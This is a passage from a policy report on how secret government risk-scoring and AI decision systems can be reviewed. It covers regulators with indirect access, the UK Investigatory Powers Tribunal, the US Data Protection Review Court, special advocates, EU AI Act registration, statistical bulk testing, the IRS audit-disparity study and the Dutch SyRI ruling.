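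This procedure suits an error like the engineer's. The directive requires police to take reasonable steps to keep data accurate, so the regulator could act on an outdated phone number even if every officer had behaved sensibly. DHS, by contrast, has exempted many of its files from the equivalent American rule. Under the directive, however, the regulator would still have to notice the reissued number without help, because nobody argues for the engineer or has to ask her questions.

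The minimal reply at the end has led to litigation. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-333/22* (2023). It concerned a man identified as BA, who worked part-time for a charity. In 2016 he applied for security clearance to help set up and take down an event in Brussels. Belgium's security authority refused because its data showed he had taken part in ten demonstrations since 2007.

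In 2020 BA's lawyer asked for access to the police data, and the regulator for police information replied that BA had only indirect access. Four months later the regulator emailed that it had carried out the necessary checks and that the data had been amended or erased "if necessary". It said Belgian law did not let it say more. BA and a human rights organisation sued. A Brussels court ruled that it had no jurisdiction, and the appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether BA had a right to challenge the regulator and whether EU law could permit such a bare reply.

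The Court of Justice ruled that a regulator makes a legally binding decision about a person when it tells them that its check is complete, whether or not it found anything wrong. The person must be able to challenge that decision in court. The judges must be able to examine the regulator's evidence and conclusions, decide whether it made all the necessary checks, and see the reasons the police recorded for keeping the file secret.

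The court also upheld the minimal reply, but did not allow countries to use it in every case. Where secrecy permits, the person should receive enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. As far as possible, national law should also leave the regulator some freedom, after a confidential discussion with the police, to report briefly what it found and corrected. Belgian law provided for the regulator to share some "contextual information", but the government never issued the decree needed to specify what kind.

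The ruling gives regulators a reason to examine a file carefully, because a judge may later inspect their work. It helps less with the decision to sue, because someone who receives the minimal reply must decide whether to pay a lawyer without knowing if there is anything to find. The process is also slow. The ruling came more than three years after the regulator's email, and it sent the dispute back to the Belgian court for a decision.

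The directive also excludes national security activities, so a regulator's right under EU law to open police files does not cover the files of intelligence services. Each country decides who checks those.

### The British tribunal

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about the intelligence services. It also hears complaints about the police and other public bodies when they use covert powers such as phone tapping. Parliament created the tribunal in 2000, and its members are senior judges and experienced lawyers.

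Anyone who believes that one of these bodies has spied on them can complain to the tribunal without paying a fee or producing evidence. They normally have a year to do so. The body must give the tribunal the documents and information it asks for. The tribunal can sit in private and read material that the complainant never sees. It can appoint its own counsel to test the government's case in those sessions, and counsel may raise points that would help the complainant.

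The tribunal can let complainants' own lawyers argue a case without revealing whether any spying took place. It holds an open hearing that assumes the allegations are true, and both sides argue about whether such conduct would be lawful. The judges then apply the answer to the real file in private. This works well for legal questions, such as whether an agency may collect a certain kind of data in bulk. It would not help the engineer much, because her case depends on who had a phone number and when.

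If the complaint succeeds, the tribunal can award compensation, cancel a warrant or order the destruction of records. It tells the complainant that they have won and, as far as secrecy allows, summarises what it found. If the complaint fails, it says only that it has made no determination in their favour, which can mean either that nobody was watching them or that the surveillance was lawful. Since the end of 2018, either side has been able to seek permission to appeal on a point of law.

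The tribunal's remit depends on who acted and which power they used, regardless of whether AI was involved. An ordinary customs model that scored the engineer from airline bookings would probably fall outside that remit, unless an intelligence service had supplied the link to the smuggler or officers had used covert powers to find that link.

### The US Data Protection Review Court

The US Data Protection Review Court (DPRC) does similar work but tells complainants less. President Biden ordered its creation in October 2022 for people in Europe who suspect that US intelligence agencies have unlawfully collected or handled their data. The US Department of Justice's *DPRC Resources* describes the court's procedure, which begins with an internal review.

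The complainant writes to a public authority in their own country, which checks their identity and passes the complaint to the Civil Liberties Protection Officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The officer investigates and can require a remedy. The complainant then has sixty days to ask the Data Protection Review Court (DPRC) to review the case, and may send in facts and legal arguments.

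Three judges with security clearances hear the case. They receive everything the officer reviewed and can ask the officer for explanations and further findings. The presiding judge picks a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who reads the same record and argues for the complainant's interests. If the judges want a different remedy, the officer consults the intelligence agencies and may describe how that remedy would affect their operations. The judges can still order it, and their decision is final and binding.

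The complainant then receives a standard sentence stating that the review "either did not identify any covered violations" or ended in a decision requiring an appropriate remedy. Because the wording is the same whatever the outcome, complainants can't tell whether they won or whether an agency ever held their data. British complainants do learn whether they won. The American approach is stricter because news of a win would confirm the surveillance. However, complainants may learn more later, because at least every five years the Secretary of Commerce must ask the agencies whether they have declassified material about a complaint, and tell the complainant if they have.

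The advocate has no lawyer-client relationship with the complainant and can contact them only through written questions, which Justice Department officials first check with the intelligence agencies for secret information. If an advocate in the engineer's case wanted to ask when she got her phone number, the agencies might object that the question would reveal why they were interested in her. To disguise its purpose, the advocate could include it in a list of twenty routine questions about jobs, addresses and accounts.

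Intelligence agencies can also ask the DPRC to review the officer's decision, for instance if they think a remedy goes too far. A special advocate still argues for the complainant but may not contact them. Under the US Department of Justice's *28 CFR 201.6* (2022), the court may not tell the complainant that the agency applied. A complainant could therefore win before the officer and then lose before the court without learning of either decision.

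The DPRC only partly meets the demand for a body that sees the whole file. The judges start from a record that an intelligence community official assembled, and it will lack any document the official missed unless the judges think to ask for it. They also decide whether an agency broke the law, and an honest mix-up over a phone number may not be illegal. The engineer could not use the court against the border agency anyway, because the court hears only complaints about signals intelligence, which mostly means intercepted communications.

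### The *Latombe* judgment

The DPRC exists largely because of EU law, which lets companies freely send personal data to another country only if protection there is essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements with the United States, in 2015 and 2020. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both rulings to failings in American surveillance practice, including the lack of adequate redress. The European Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023, after the United States set up the DPRC. The French politician Philippe Latombe asked the EU's General Court to annul the new arrangement.

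The General Court dismissed Latombe's case on September 3, 2025. He had argued that the DPRC was neither independent nor properly established by law, since it rests on a regulation from the Attorney General, who also appoints the judges. The General Court held that the rules must sufficiently guarantee independence, whatever kind of legal text they appear in, and found that the rules on appointing and dismissing judges did so. The judges serve renewable four-year terms, and the Attorney General does not supervise them and can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity.

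Latombe also objected that US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from an independent authority. According to Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*, the judges held that later review is enough and that the DPRC provides it. This part of the ruling is more important for secret decisions generally, because the judges accepted a closed court that complainants can barely communicate with as an adequate check on surveillance that no judge approved beforehand.

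The General Court assessed American law as it stood in 2023. A post on the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2025) points out that this departs from earlier Court of Justice rulings, which looked at the situation at the time of the appeal. The difference may decide the case, because a different US administration was in office when Latombe appealed on October 31, 2025. Two of the four grounds listed in the Court of Justice of the European Union's notice of the appeal, *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), repeat his challenge to the DPRC's independence and legal basis. The other two concern bulk collection.

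Duball (2026) reported in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* on November 19 that Latombe was still waiting for a ruling on the appeal. By then the US Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, letting the president remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The campaign group noyb argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the decision undermines the whole arrangement, and that the DPRC's independence rests on an executive order that the president can change at any time. A European Commission official quoted by Duball answered that the decision mainly concerns the commercial side of the arrangement and has little to do with government access to data. That is a fair answer about the Supreme Court case, but it does not address noyb's point about the executive order.

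### Special advocates and the rule of silence

In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a man facing deportation from Britain on national security grounds had no effective way to challenge the secret case against him. Britain responded in 1997 by introducing special advocates and creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a court that can consider closed material, meaning evidence that the judge sees but the affected person does not. In 2013 Parliament extended closed hearings to ordinary civil cases.

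The person keeps their own lawyers for the open part of the case. A government law officer appoints the special advocate, who at first has only the open evidence and can talk freely with the person. Once the government serves the closed material, the advocate may not discuss the case with the person without the court's permission. The person can still write to the advocate through their own lawyers, but the advocate can do little more than acknowledge the letter.

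In the closed hearing, the advocate usually starts by arguing that some of the material does not need to be secret. The advocate then challenges what remains secret by cross-examining government witnesses and looking for innocent explanations. Courts sometimes order the government to give the person a summary, called a gist, that leaves out the protected details.

A special advocate who has read the closed material must get the court's permission to ask the person affected a question. The government sees the request and can object, and even if the court grants it, the government learns which line of defence the advocate is pursuing. In 2011 most of Britain's special advocates told the government in a joint response that closed hearings were inherently unfair.

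The early meeting is still an advantage over the DPRC, if the advocate uses it well. A careful advocate would ask the engineer about every phone number, address, employer and bank account she had used in the past ten years, before knowing which of them mattered. When the closed file arrived with a phone number from four years ago, the advocate would already know that the engineer got that number later. The same questions could also help the man whose sister hid money in his account, whose case an internal advocate could only guess at.

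Using a special advocate requires the person to know that there is a case. British special advocates mostly act for people who have received a decision, such as a deportation order, and want to know the evidence behind it. If secrecy also bars notice, nobody can arrange for the advocate to meet the person without revealing that there is a case.

| Question | Indirect access under Article 17 | Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Data Protection Review Court | British closed hearings |
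|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case? | The person, or the regulator itself | Anyone who believes a body used covert powers against them | The person, after internal review, or an intelligence agency | Someone challenging a decision they know about |
| What does the body see? | All the person's data and anything else it needs | Whatever it requires public bodies to hand over | The internal officer's record and any additions it requests | The open and closed evidence |
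| Who argues for the person? | Nobody | Their own lawyers in open hearings, and sometimes the tribunal's counsel in closed ones | A special advocate | Their own lawyers in open hearings and a special advocate in closed ones |
| Can it bind the agency? | Yes, and a court can review its work | Yes, with a limited right of appeal | Yes, and its decision is final | Yes, with a right of appeal on points of law |
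| What does the person learn? | At least that checks took place | Whether they won | One standard sentence, win or lose | The result and the open reasons |

The best arrangement for the engineer would combine the regulator's powers with a special advocate like Britain's. The directive lets countries adopt stronger safeguards than it requires, so a country could appoint an advocate for Article 17 checks, at least when the police refuse a correction. The cost would be modest if the advocate took only disputed cases.

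### What the EU AI Act adds

A reviewer who opens the engineer's file may find a high score without knowing which model produced it, what data the model uses or how many other people it scores. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, should eventually help. It classes as high-risk many of the systems that police, migration and border authorities use, including those that assess the risk posed by someone who wants to enter the EU.

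Developers of high-risk systems, and public authorities that use them, must register them in an EU database, most of which anyone can read. Article 49(4) of the EU AI Act puts systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national regulators can read. Each country must give this regulatory role to its data protection regulator or to a body with comparable independence, so the body that reads the secure section may also be the one that carries out indirect access.

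Under Article 49(4) as passed in 2024, secure entries omit the description of a system's input data and operating logic and the summary of its expected effects on fundamental rights, both of which ordinary entries include. The regulator would learn from the register that a border agency scores passengers, but not that the model matches phone numbers.

To find that out, the regulator has to use its other powers. The national authorities that enforce the Act can demand a system's technical documentation and training data, and its source code if they need it. When a police or immigration authority has developed the system itself, the documentation stays on that authority's premises, and only staff with the right security clearance may see it. Article 77 also gives other public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, access to documents. The European Union's *Regulation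 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires these bodies to send their requests to the authority that enforces the Act, which must answer without undue delay. They keep any power they already had to request documents directly from the agency.

These rules give access to the system, while data protection law governs access to the engineer's own file. The two kinds of access are most useful together. For example, a regulator who knows that the model matches phone numbers has a reason to check the dates on the engineer's number.

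The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Because the use must be exclusive, a border agency cannot exempt its passenger model merely by sharing the results with a security service. The treatment of tax and customs authorities may be a bigger gap. According to the Act's preamble, AI that these authorities use in administrative proceedings does not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. A customs office that scored travellers for smuggling might therefore argue that it had nothing to register.

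Most of these duties have not started. The July amendments moved the main high-risk rules for systems of this kind from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers migration, and the National Law Review confirms that it covers law enforcement. The registration rules are in another part of the Act, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were also postponed. Registration therefore probably cannot begin in earnest before December 2027, and regulators probably cannot demand documents that nobody has to write yet.

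A system that enters service before the new date can stay in use without meeting the high-risk rules as long as its design does not change significantly. The 2024 text set August 2030 as the compliance deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

### People who do not know that they have a case

Almost all these procedures start only when the affected person acts. The engineer might act, but the target of secret monitoring would not. Someone who receives an ordinary-looking refusal may never suspect that a model was involved. Critics can fairly say that most victims of a secret mistake are neither suspicious nor well informed, so an independent body would not protect them.

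Complainants need less knowledge than the objection implies, which partly answers it. According to the Law Enforcement Directive's preamble, people should be able to exercise their right of access "easily and at reasonable intervals", so anyone could ask for a check every year or two, even if they suspected nothing. In practice, though, few people will write regularly to a regulator they have barely heard of.

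The better reply is that the body can act on its own initiative. Article 46 of the directive requires regulators to monitor how the police apply the rules as well as to answer requests, and they have the same powers in both roles. Britain divides the work between a tribunal, which hears complaints, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge who inspects public bodies' use of covert powers without waiting for complaints. If the commissioner finds an error that caused someone significant harm, and considers it in the public interest to tell them, the commissioner must inform them of the error and of any right to go to the tribunal. An inspection can therefore lead to a complaint from someone who did not know they had a case.

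A secret check has no complainant, so it lacks some of the protection that the Court of Justice created. BA could challenge the Belgian regulator because it wrote to him. If a regulator opens the engineer's file on its own initiative, sees nothing odd and closes it, nobody can tell a judge that the regulator missed the reissued number. A country could fill this gap by giving a special advocate the right to take such cases to court.

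The body also has to decide whose files to open. Suppose, with invented figures, that a regulator can read 300 files a year and the border agency's model flags 50,000 travellers. If the regulator picks at random, the engineer's chance of a review each year is about 1 in 170. If the agency must report everyone whom officers have searched five times without finding anything, and there are 900 such people, her chance rises to 1 in 3. Travellers whom officers have searched only once or twice would still be very unlikely to get a review, even if the same fault in the model had flagged thousands of them.

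## The case for testing all of a system's decisions

A reviewer who opens the engineer's file sees a phone match with a smuggler, which looks like reasonable evidence. Someone who compares 5,000 flagged travellers with 5,000 others may notice that far more of the flagged travellers got a new phone number in the past two years. Neither a regulator nor an internal reviewer could see that pattern in any single file.

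Supporters of bulk testing want to check a secret system by examining large numbers of its decisions. The tester needs the agency's records but does not have to notify anyone, wait for a complaint or guess which travellers the system has wronged. The approach also fits M-24-10's call for oversight "of the AI".

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a border agency screens 1,000,000 travellers, of whom 100 are smugglers. Its model flags 90% of the smugglers and 0.5% of everyone else. It therefore flags 90 smugglers and about 5,000 innocent travellers, so less than 2% of its flags are correct.

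The system flags 90% of smugglers and 0.5% of innocent travellers. A flagged traveller is over 98% likely to be innocent, though an official who knows only those two rates might assume she is probably a smuggler. Innocent travellers outnumber smugglers by about 10,000 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 0.5% of them produces far more flags than the smugglers do. If engineers cut that rate to 0.1%, about eleven in twelve flags would still be wrong.

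This figure should affect what the agency does with a flag. A 2% chance of finding a smuggler may justify a quick look inside a bag, but it is a poor reason to stop someone boarding. Neither the officer handling a file nor a judge reviewing it can learn the figure from that file.

### How many cases to check

A fairly small sample of flagged cases is informative. A tester who draws 300 of them at random and investigates each one thoroughly will find about five smugglers and 295 innocent people, and so quickly learn that most flags are wrong. The sample also helps explain why. If reissued phone numbers cause 200 of the 5,000 wrong flags, about 12 of the 300 cases should involve one, which is enough for an alert tester to notice.

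Testing the same number of cleared cases reveals much less. Suppose the tester investigates 300 randomly chosen travellers whom the model cleared, and finds no smugglers. If 1% of all cleared travellers were smugglers, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of cleared travellers are smugglers. But 1% of the 995,000 cleared travellers is almost 10,000 people, and there are only 100 smugglers in total, so a model that missed every smuggler would almost certainly pass this test.

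To show with the same confidence that the model misses fewer than half of the smugglers, the tester would have to investigate about 58,000 cleared travellers, more than any agency will investigate, and find no smugglers among them.

The tester should therefore sample the two groups differently. For flagged cases, the tester can take a random sample and add extra cases with the most serious outcomes, such as refusals of entry. For cleared cases, the tester should look where misses are likely, such as among travellers who scored just below the threshold. The tester can also check whether the model had cleared smugglers whom officers caught through a tip or a sniffer dog. These two sources show what kind of smuggler the model misses, but they don't give an overall miss rate. A random sample of cleared cases is worthwhile when errors are common, as they are in tax returns.

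Wrong flags affect innocent travellers more than misses do, but misses also affect them indirectly. An agency that doesn't know how many smugglers it misses may lower its flagging threshold to be safe, and would then flag more innocent people.

### Methods of testing

One method is random re-decision, in which officials decide a random sample of cases afresh without seeing the model's output. If the model flagged 300 travellers and the officials would have flagged only 20 of them, the agency needs to explain the difference. Hiding the output guards against automation bias, but officials may still repeat the model's mistakes if they read the same records. For part of the sample, the tester should check facts at their source, such as the phone company in the engineer's case.

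Human decisions are also an imperfect standard. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, then applies a statistical correction for errors that its examiners miss in these audits. The correction nearly doubles the estimate of tax that individuals underreport, from $145 billion to $278 billion, according to *Tax Gap* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

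Planted test cases avoid this problem because the tester invents the records and knows the right answers. They also let the tester estimate misses with little work. If a tester runs 300 invented smugglers through a copy of the system and it flags 270, the catch rate for smugglers of that kind is probably between 86% and 93%. To isolate a fault, the tester could invent two travellers who are identical except that one has a smuggler's old phone number, and compare their scores. But the tester has to think of checking for reissued numbers, and invented smugglers will tend to resemble those the agency already knows how to catch.

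A tester can also compare error rates across groups, such as nationalities or age groups. This requires knowing how often the system flags innocent members of each group, because overall flag rates may differ if some groups break the rule more often. Agencies usually learn the truth only about people they investigate, which can bias the comparison. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, avoided this bias by using the IRS's random audits. They found that misreporting became steadily more common as income rose, although the IRS had recently audited the lowest earners as often as the highest.

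A system can pass all these tests at launch and still get worse later. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, discusses this problem, called model drift, in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). Drift is a change in the relationship between a model's input data and its predictions, and it might follow a major change in tax law. An agency can monitor drift by tracking figures such as the share of people flagged and the share of flags that prove right. TIGTA cites GAO's advice that agencies decide how much drift is acceptable and retrain a model that exceeds the limit. A border agency that monitored drift might notice wrong flags rising as phone companies reissued more numbers.

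### The US tax audit study

The best example of bulk testing in a secret system comes from US tax audits. The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential and does not record taxpayers' race or use it to choose whom to audit. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that the IRS nevertheless audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2025.

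The team included university researchers and staff from the IRS and the Treasury. They had records of about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 ordinary audits, along with nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS also told members of the team how it selected returns, but limited what they could publish. Treasury economists handled the steps that required taxpayers' names and passed anonymised results to the rest of the team.

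To estimate race, the researchers combined each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood with public data on how common each was among Black people and others. About 12% of the US population is Black, so the odds that a random taxpayer is Black start at 12 to 88. Suppose her first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, her surname twice as common, and her neighbourhood five times as common. Multiplying 12 by 3, 2 and 5 gives odds of 360 to 88, or a probability of about 80%. This method assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race. The researchers acknowledged that this is probably false, and got similar results when they used neighbourhood alone.

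They then estimated the gap in two ways. The first method counts each taxpayer partly in each group, according to the probability that she is Black. This blurs the groups together and understates the gap. It gave audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. The second method fits a straight line to the relationship between that probability and the audit rate. It overstates the gap, because names and neighbourhoods also reflect things like income that affect audits. The true gap should lie between the two estimates. To check this, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, where people had stated their own race, and found that the first method understated the gap and the second overstated it.

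Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. Differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants accounted for 70% to 73% of the gap in the main breakdown, and for 32% to 83% in other breakdowns. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely as other claimants to be audited, so the gap did not arise simply because Black taxpayers were more likely to claim the credit.

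### How the researchers traced the cause

The random audits suggested that Black claimants underreported more tax on average, but the IRS audited them more often even than others who had underreported similar amounts. Elzayn and colleagues simulated several selection rules on the randomly audited returns, keeping the total number of audits the same. Two of the rules assume that the IRS already knows the result of every audit. No agency could use these rules in practice, but they separate the effect of each rule's goal from the effect of prediction errors.

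| Selection rule | Audit rate for Black claimants | Audit rate for other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection for 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest actual underpayment of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual overclaim of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |

If the IRS had looked for the largest underpayments of any kind, it would have audited Black claimants less often than others. They are audited more often when the goal is to find people who claimed too much in refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. Public documents describe this as the goal of the main program for selecting EITC returns.

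The two goals target different mistakes. The largest underpayments mostly come from people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Large overclaims usually involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. That error was more common on Black claimants' returns. The researchers suggest that lower marriage rates probably contribute, because someone who lives with a partner they aren't married to often cannot claim the partner's child.

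The choice of goal does not explain the whole gap. A perfect search for credit overclaims would have produced a smaller gap than the actual one, so prediction errors probably added to it. The IRS uses birth records to check who a child's parents are, and the father's details were missing more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

The IRS had a practical reason to prefer auditing credit overclaims. An audit of a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370 on average, compared with $23 for other claimants. The researchers estimated that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but their simulations left out some of the agency's aims, such as deterring other taxpayers from cheating.

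No taxpayer could have discovered any of this from her own case. If audited, she would have received a letter asking her to prove that a child lived with her, but 97% of Black claimants were not audited. A reviewer of her file might have found a gap in the birth record and agreed that the audit was reasonable. The researchers found the pattern without contacting any taxpayers or revealing the selection criteria, which US law protects.

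### What the IRS changed

In May 2023, four months after an early version of the study appeared, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency's initial findings supported the study's conclusion. He also promised that the IRS would use estimates of race only to analyse past audits and never to select taxpayers. In a second letter that September, the IRS (2023) said its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It said it had changed how its risk scores treated information about where children live, planned far fewer audits of refundable credits, and was preparing to test two other ways of selecting returns.

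TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reports that the division that handles most EITC audits started about 184,000 in the 2023 fiscal year and 87,000 in 2024, a fall of 53%. The division also introduced a new scoring model. One of the two pilots looks for questionable business expenses among people who claim refundable credits, which follows up the study's finding about complex returns.

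Cutting audits spares many people, but a smaller programme could still audit Black claimants at three times the rate of others. TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, and the agency agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. The IRS had begun to analyse the new model's results by race but thought it too early to report them while most audits remained open. A subcommittee of the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity had also been unable to tell whether the changes would work. Its *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) urged the IRS to let in more outside researchers and routinely stress-test its algorithms for bias.

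The subcommittee also wanted the IRS to collect data on race. Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, cautioned in Bloomberg Government's *IRS Purge of Bias in Low-Income Audits Threatened by GOP Cuts* that far fewer people answered such questions when some agencies made them voluntary.

Testers also need a sound definition of a correct flag. The IRS judges its selection partly by the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the tax bill unchanged. According to GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (April 2024), an audit also counts as a change if the taxpayer never replies and the IRS denies the claim by default. Someone who moved and missed the letter therefore counts as a correct flag. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. Because the agency plans new audits partly from past results, it could keep choosing people who don't answer letters and counting them as successes.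 GAO recommended calculating the rate without these cases, and the IRS agreed.

Similar gaps exist in the agency's newer AI models. TIGTA found that the IRS had tested them before use but had no adequate process for checking whether they performed better in use than the old methods. In March 2021 the agency began using a model that looks for unusual entries in corporate tax returns. Four years later, the division responsible had no specific data on the results of the resulting audits. In a pilot of another model, for individual returns, examiners found more tax per hour but also audited more people who owed nothing extra. A tester who looked only at revenue would have judged the pilot a success. The IRS had not decided whether to deploy the model.

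Nobody can test a system they don't know exists. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive for public reporting or were exempt research projects. GAO also found that even the internal list omitted several AI tools for building criminal cases. The research unit that estimates taxpayers' race for the IRS told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time, so the agency may struggle to do the yearly monitoring it promised.

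### Reopening past cases

Critics object that a low average error rate doesn't help the person whom the system wrongly flags. An agency could halve its error rate while officers kept searching the engineer every month. Supporters of bulk testing can answer by proposing a look-back duty. When a tester finds a fault, this duty would require the agency to reopen every case the fault may have affected, even if no one has complained.

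Suppose the tester's 300 flagged cases reveal the problem with reissued phone numbers. The agency would stop using old numbers as links, then run the corrected model on its stored records and list everyone whose result changed, which in the earlier example would be about 200 people, including the engineer. An official would then review each flag and correct the records, as in an internal review. If the agency had refused someone a benefit or a visa, it would decide the case again. To work out whom the fault affected, the agency must keep the original data, the model version and the result for every decision.

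In its two letters, the IRS promised changes to future audits but did not mention reopening old ones. Reviewing past audits would have been harder than reviewing past decisions at the border, because many of the audited taxpayers had claimed too much, and a biased selection does not entitle them to keep the money. Those who lost a refund because they never replied have a stronger case, since, as Elzayn and colleagues note, silence does not necessarily mean a person was ineligible. The IRS could have written to these people again, or checked their claims against the birth records it has since improved. The job would have been large. For 2014 alone, the agency carried out roughly 270,000 audits of EITC claimants before paying their refunds, though only some ended without a reply.

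The cost also gives an agency a reason not to look for faults. If finding one means reopening 50,000 cases, a manager may prefer a smaller sample or a vaguer test. A fixed testing schedule would help, as would a rule that someone outside the unit chooses the sample. Some harm can't be repaired by the time anyone finds the fault. Clearing the engineer's name, for example, would not undo the eleven searches.

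A look-back also helps only if there is a fault to find. Most of the 5,000 innocent travellers in the example might simply resemble smugglers in the data because they pay cash, book late and travel alone. The model would then be working as intended, so no correction would produce a list of people to clear. A fail-safe such as the ten-minute inspection would limit the harm to them but would do little for the man whose sister hid money in his bank account. His case fits no pattern that a tester could recognise, and he cannot explain the deposit unless someone tells him it matters.

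## The case for telling the person something in every case

An internal advocate, a judge with the whole file and a tester with thousands of files would all have to guess why a large sum passed through the benefit claimant's bank account. Some people therefore argue that no reviewer fully replaces the affected person, and that a government must disclose something to anyone it makes a serious decision against.

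Supporters of this view don't object to secret investigations. A border agency may study the engineer's bookings without telling her. But before an agency refuses someone a flight, a visa or a benefit, it must tell them something specific enough to answer. If it cannot disclose that much about a system's result, it should not base the decision on that result. It can still use the result as a lead and look for other evidence.

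Supporters have to say which decisions are serious enough to require telling the person something. A single bag search probably isn't, but eleven searches, each with an hour or two of questioning, probably are, even though no official ever decided to search the engineer eleven times.

### How much an agency can disclose

An agency can choose among several levels of disclosure.

| What the agency discloses | What the engineer would learn | What she could do |
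|---|---|---|
| That a system exists | The border agency scores passengers before they land | Guess that a score explains the searches |
| How it works in general | The model compares booking details with records of past cases | Suspect an old address or phone number |
| That officials used it on her | A high score led to her searches | Complain, without knowing what to correct |
| The gist of the result | One of her contact details also appears in an investigation file | List her phone numbers and addresses, with dates |
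| Full reasons | The smuggler's name, the number and its weight in the score | Contest every step |

General descriptions reveal little that an agency needs to keep secret, because everyone reads the same text. DHS already publishes one for its Automated Targeting System. But general descriptions also help the engineer least, because she can't supply the missing fact until she has the gist of the reasons. Full reasons would help her little more than the gist and would expose the investigation of the smuggler.

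A gist can also be too vague to use. If the agency wrote only that it had concerns about her associations, she would not know what evidence to send. A reasonable test is whether an innocent person could tell from the gist which facts might clear them.

### Delayed notice

Sometimes an agency can't safely disclose the gist now but could later. US law on search warrants offers a model. A judge can let officers search a home and delay telling the occupant, normally for up to 30 days. To extend the delay, officers must give the judge an updated reason, and each extension should normally last no more than 90 days.

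The delay ends on a fixed date unless someone extends it. The decision to extend it should belong to a judge or an independent review body that can read the file, because investigators have the same lopsided incentives as an internal reviewer and would nearly always find a reason to extend the delay.

Applying for an extension would also make the border agency look at the engineer's case again. If it had 90 days from her first search and wanted more time, it would have to explain to a judge what it had learned about her since then. After three clean searches it would have little to report, and the judge might ask how long she had used the phone number.

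Delayed notice doesn't work well when an agency is keeping its selection methods secret, because that secrecy has no natural end. Waiting also does harm. The phone company may delete its old records in the meantime, and a man who has lost his benefits still has to pay his rent. Supporters can answer that an agency should be free to investigate during the delay but, except in an emergency, should not refuse anyone anything important.

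### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

The Dutch government lost in court after disclosing very little about Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), which linked records from benefits offices, municipalities, the tax authority and other bodies to look for fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how it worked. A risk model gave people points when their records matched certain indicators, and anyone above a cut-off became a potential hit. Analysts at a government inspectorate removed hits they thought were false and sent the rest to the agencies as risk reports, which could stay on a register for two years.

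The government announced each SyRI project in its official gazette. It had no duty to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a report on them, but they could ask whether the register mentioned them. Parliamentary papers gave a few examples of what might count as suspicious, including a bank balance that had grown very fast within a year, which would fit the man with his sister's money.

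Civil rights groups sued, and a trade union federation joined them. The government described the model as a simple decision tree but would not show it even to the judges, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges said they could not check this description, and they ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

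The Hague District Court found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report. It also considered the analysts' check for false positives insufficient, partly because neither the public nor the people concerned could find out how the analysts made the final selection. No independent body reviewed beforehand whether a project needed all the data it used. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges struggled to think of any personal data outside them.

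The judgment gives less support to a universal duty of disclosure than these findings suggest. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to intrude on privacy, and that risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. They refused to order the government to give the claimants the model. They also wrote that the law needed to provide either insight into the model or other legal safeguards to make up for the lack of insight. A similar system might therefore survive a legal challenge if an independent body could inspect it. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so no higher court has clarified the point.

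### Passenger data in the EU

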